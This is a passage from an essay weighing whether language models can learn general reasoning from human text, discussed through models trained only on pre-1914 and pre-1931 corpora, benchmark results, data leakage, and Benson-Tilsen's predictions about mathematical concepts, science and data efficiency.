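Even a modern base model isn't a clean test of what can be learned from human text, because the web now contains answers to many tests and a great deal of writing by language models. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to generate part of Qwen3's pretraining text. Several teams have avoided this problem by training models only on old documents. A corpus from before 1914 can't contain machine-written solutions, and anything people discovered later can be used to test the model.

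A team of economic historians trained an early family of such models, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off years between 1913 and 1946. Two larger models followed in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained for about two and a half passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's libraries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals.

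Luo and colleagues gave these models and others two multiple-choice tests. ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, consists of school science questions, divided into an easy set and a harder one. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on each.

| Base model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
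|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM scores close to GPT-2 XL on the harder science questions, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability". But GPT-2 XL does barely better than guessing on those questions, so the similar scores are very little evidence that TypewriterLM can reason.

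Their experiment with language style is more informative. They selected HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2 to 41.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie scored 52.3 on the rewritten questions, almost as high as Qwen3-4B. Much of the apparent weakness of the models trained on old text therefore came from unfamiliarity with modern English. However, Talkie has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and choosing a sensible ending for a cooking scene is a weak test of reasoning.

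Levine and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on web text. Talkie did worse on average, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that bad transcription explains part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, training on books transcribed by ordinary scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on the same books transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

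The researchers' most interesting test was computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They put a few Python functions in the prompt and gave models trained on old text 100 attempts to write each new one. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly and steadily as the researchers used more computation. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

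The correct program differs from an example by only one character, but the model is unlikely to have found it by chance. A function of 80 characters has about 7,500 possible one-character changes, so 100 random changes would include the right one only about 1 per cent of the time. Levine and colleagues think the success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. People had written about ciphers and how to undo them long before 1930, so the idea was available, but the model had to apply it to symbols that appeared only in the prompt. This is a small example of reasoning beyond the corpus. However, all the correct programs were either as close to an example as this one or a single line long, such as one that adds two numbers.

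### Leaks, and what a failure would mean

These tests require a corpus free of later knowledge, which is difficult to ensure. An earlier version of Talkie could name the American president of 1936 and list his laws, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books may contain modern introductions, and catalogues may give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a publication that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue listed the whole series under its first year.

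To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The version of TypewriterLM that they had trained further on 287,860 question-and-answer pairs showed real knowledge of 0.6 per cent of the events after 1913, but of only 20.3 per cent of the events before its cut-off. If it recalls leaked facts as rarely as legitimate ones, about 3 per cent of the later events may have left traces in its training data. Even a leak this small would ruin a test of scientific discovery if it included a physics textbook.

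Further training may bring in modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern knowledge out by accepting only answers made from the words of an old source and a short list of common words. But later training can also bring out knowledge a model already has. Talkie's base model gave both the right year and correct details for 2.9 per cent of events before its cut-off, while the conversational version did so for 34.5 per cent. Most of that knowledge probably came from the old corpus, though the base model rarely produced it when asked.

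A stricter test would be whether a model can make a discovery. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Levine and colleagues mention a similar question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If a model did this from a neutral prompt, and no later text had leaked into its training data, it would very strongly support the case for text. The prompt would matter a lot, because a tester who knows the answer could give much of it away by mentioning curved geometry and the orbit of Mercury together.

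Failure would show much less than success, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. The existing models may also have too little text to learn from. If reasoning saves 0.01 bits per token, the illustrative figure used earlier, TypewriterLM's corpus would supply 540 million bits of evidence for a reasoning procedure, about an eleventh of the genome figure, and Talkie's would supply 2.6 billion, about two fifths. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which would raise the evidence above the genome figure. So the 2026 models might not become general reasoners even if the case for text is correct.

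### What the successes required

Once a machine has done a task, we should lower our estimate of what the task requires. This is Benson-Tilsen's "missing update", and it follows from ordinary probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model reasons generally and a 90 per cent chance that a certain exam requires general reasoning. If the exam doesn't require it, the model can pass by using patterns from its training data. The model passes. The chance that it reasons generally rises to about 53 per cent, and the chance that the exam requires general reasoning falls to about 47 per cent. Anyone who makes only the first change will treat a pass on the next exam of the same kind as stronger evidence of general reasoning than it is.

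The same arithmetic limits how often a sceptic can use this reply. Suppose the model passes ten exams in different subjects. If each exam had an independent 10 per cent chance of being passable without general reasoning, the chance that all ten were would be one in ten billion, and general reasoning would be almost certain. But if all ten are passable without it for one shared reason, the later passes add nothing and the estimate stays at 53 per cent. Benson-Tilsen gives such a reason, which is that models are trained on short, scorable tasks. So the missing update is persuasive for a new set of exam questions, but much less so for games without instructions, unless practice on thousands of similar games turns out to explain the scores.

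Demski had taken the argument seriously himself. He told Benson-Tilsen that he had expected machines this fluent in conversation to have much more actual understanding. But he also considered it possible that no update is missing and that the other expected abilities will arrive later, as better aeroplanes followed the first ones. This was one reason his forecasts were split into a short and a long scenario.

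Benson-Tilsen asked why success on a growing list of tasks should imply success on truly novel ones. Demski answered that each known weakness might have its own remedy, such as larger models, better use of data or training that rewards honesty. Mateusz, an attendee, compared this to whack-a-mole and said that Demski should expect weaknesses nobody had named yet. Demski expected researchers to keep building tests like the ARC-AGI series to expose them, and companies to keep training models to pass those tests. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with his expectation. Benson-Tilsen's reply still applies, though, since a system could master one set of tasks after another without becoming much more creative. And if each remedy is a new kind of training, the progress supports Demski's forecast rather than the idea that models learn to reason by imitation.

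### Can imitation teach open-ended learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning in an open-ended way. People do this over months and years, as each new idea changes how they understand the next. A student who begins chemistry in September can use ideas by the following summer that would have meant nothing to her at the start.

To predict what a student will write after a year of study, a language model would have to compute how that year changes her. Her brain learns by gradually changing its connections, and each change affects what she can learn next. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effects of that process in the calculations it does between one token and the next. The training data are little help, since hardly any documents follow one person's learning from beginning to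 end.

In-context learning is a counterexample, but it involves much less text. A prompt of a million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which the heavy reader from the earlier comparison would finish in less than two weeks. A model can also write notes for itself and read them later. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this kind of help matters a great deal, because better management of stored information raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Still, notes work best for conclusions that the reader already has the concepts to understand. A student who kept her notebook but forgot every concept she had learned would have to start the course again.

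*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that a language model continually trained on its experiences by methods like today's still wouldn't pick up new analogies or create concepts as quickly as people do, because it would need too much data for each. The essay also cautions against assuming that the first working version of an idea has the idea's full power. For example, playing against oneself is a powerful way to learn, but a program that plays board games against a copy of itself has a much poorer version of this method than evolution or a child at play does.

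Byrnes's argument seems strong against the view that a fixed imitator of human text could replace a human researcher for years at a time, but weaker against the view that text can yield general reasoning. A person who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve an unfamiliar puzzle. If continual learning needs its own training method, text might provide the reasoning and the new method might let the model build on it over time. A simpler explanation for some of the models' trouble with long projects is that they have had very little practice. Students who have only written short essays often find their first dissertation hard too, though they usually learn how to do it in one or two attempts.

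### Three predictions

Sceptics can answer Demski's worry about a shrinking definition of creativity by naming the decisive tasks in advance. When a commenter on one of his essays asked for some, Benson-Tilsen named three that a general intelligence could do but that he didn't expect from AI soon. The first was to come up on its own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as those humans devise. The second was to do insightful science on its own. The third was to match the language models of the time after training on 1/300 as much data.

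He gave the list reluctantly. He pointed out that people judge whether a defendant acted intentionally without a definition precise enough to bet on, so he thought he should be able to say that models plainly don't understand things, and discuss that, without one too. That fairly describes ordinary life. But other people think the same models plainly do understand, so a dispute about machines needs some test that both sides accept.

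The most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One result concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, can be zero. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

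Even if most of the manuscripts are correct, that wouldn't show that they pass Benson-Tilsen's first test, which is about concepts. A computer can check a proof but can't tell whether a definition is worth having. Mathematicians show a definition's worth by using it in their own work, which takes years. The results may also be gains of the "algebraic" kind he expected, where the right concepts already exist and only need to be manipulated. The manuscripts are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat known mathematics, but they don't yet settle his narrower question.

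A commenter suggested a sharper version of the test. A system would have to solve over 95 per cent of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, starting from only the axioms of set theory and without seeing human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen said that this would be "really crazy to see", because the system would have to reinvent most of the definitions people use, and that it would probably satisfy his first test. He was much less sure about a score of 25 per cent, since some of the problems might need few new concepts. The commenter also mentioned AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, but neither meets this standard. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and was trained on problems written by people, and AlphaGeometry used a program that already contained rules of geometry.

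The record on insightful science is more disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026). If so, the discovery may be real and useful, but the AI didn't make it on its own. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the second prediction has held up so far in that no clear, undisputed counterexample has appeared.

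The third test is the easiest to put in numbers. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. One three-hundredth of that is 50 billion, slightly less than TypewriterLM's corpus. TypewriterLM is much less capable than Llama 3, but its data may partly explain this, since Luo and colleagues were trying to keep out modern knowledge and their text was old and badly transcribed. The BabyLM models use far less text but are also much less capable than modern models. No published system seems to have matched modern models with 300 times less text.

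Benson-Tilsen anticipated one way someone might appear to close the gap. They could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and then claim to have needed very little data. He said he would reject this, since one could equally copy the large model's parameters and claim to have used no data at all. In both cases, the result would depend on the data that trained the large model. He expected people to accuse him of moving the goalposts, but that accusation would be wrong here because he stated the exclusion beforehand and it follows from the purpose of the test.
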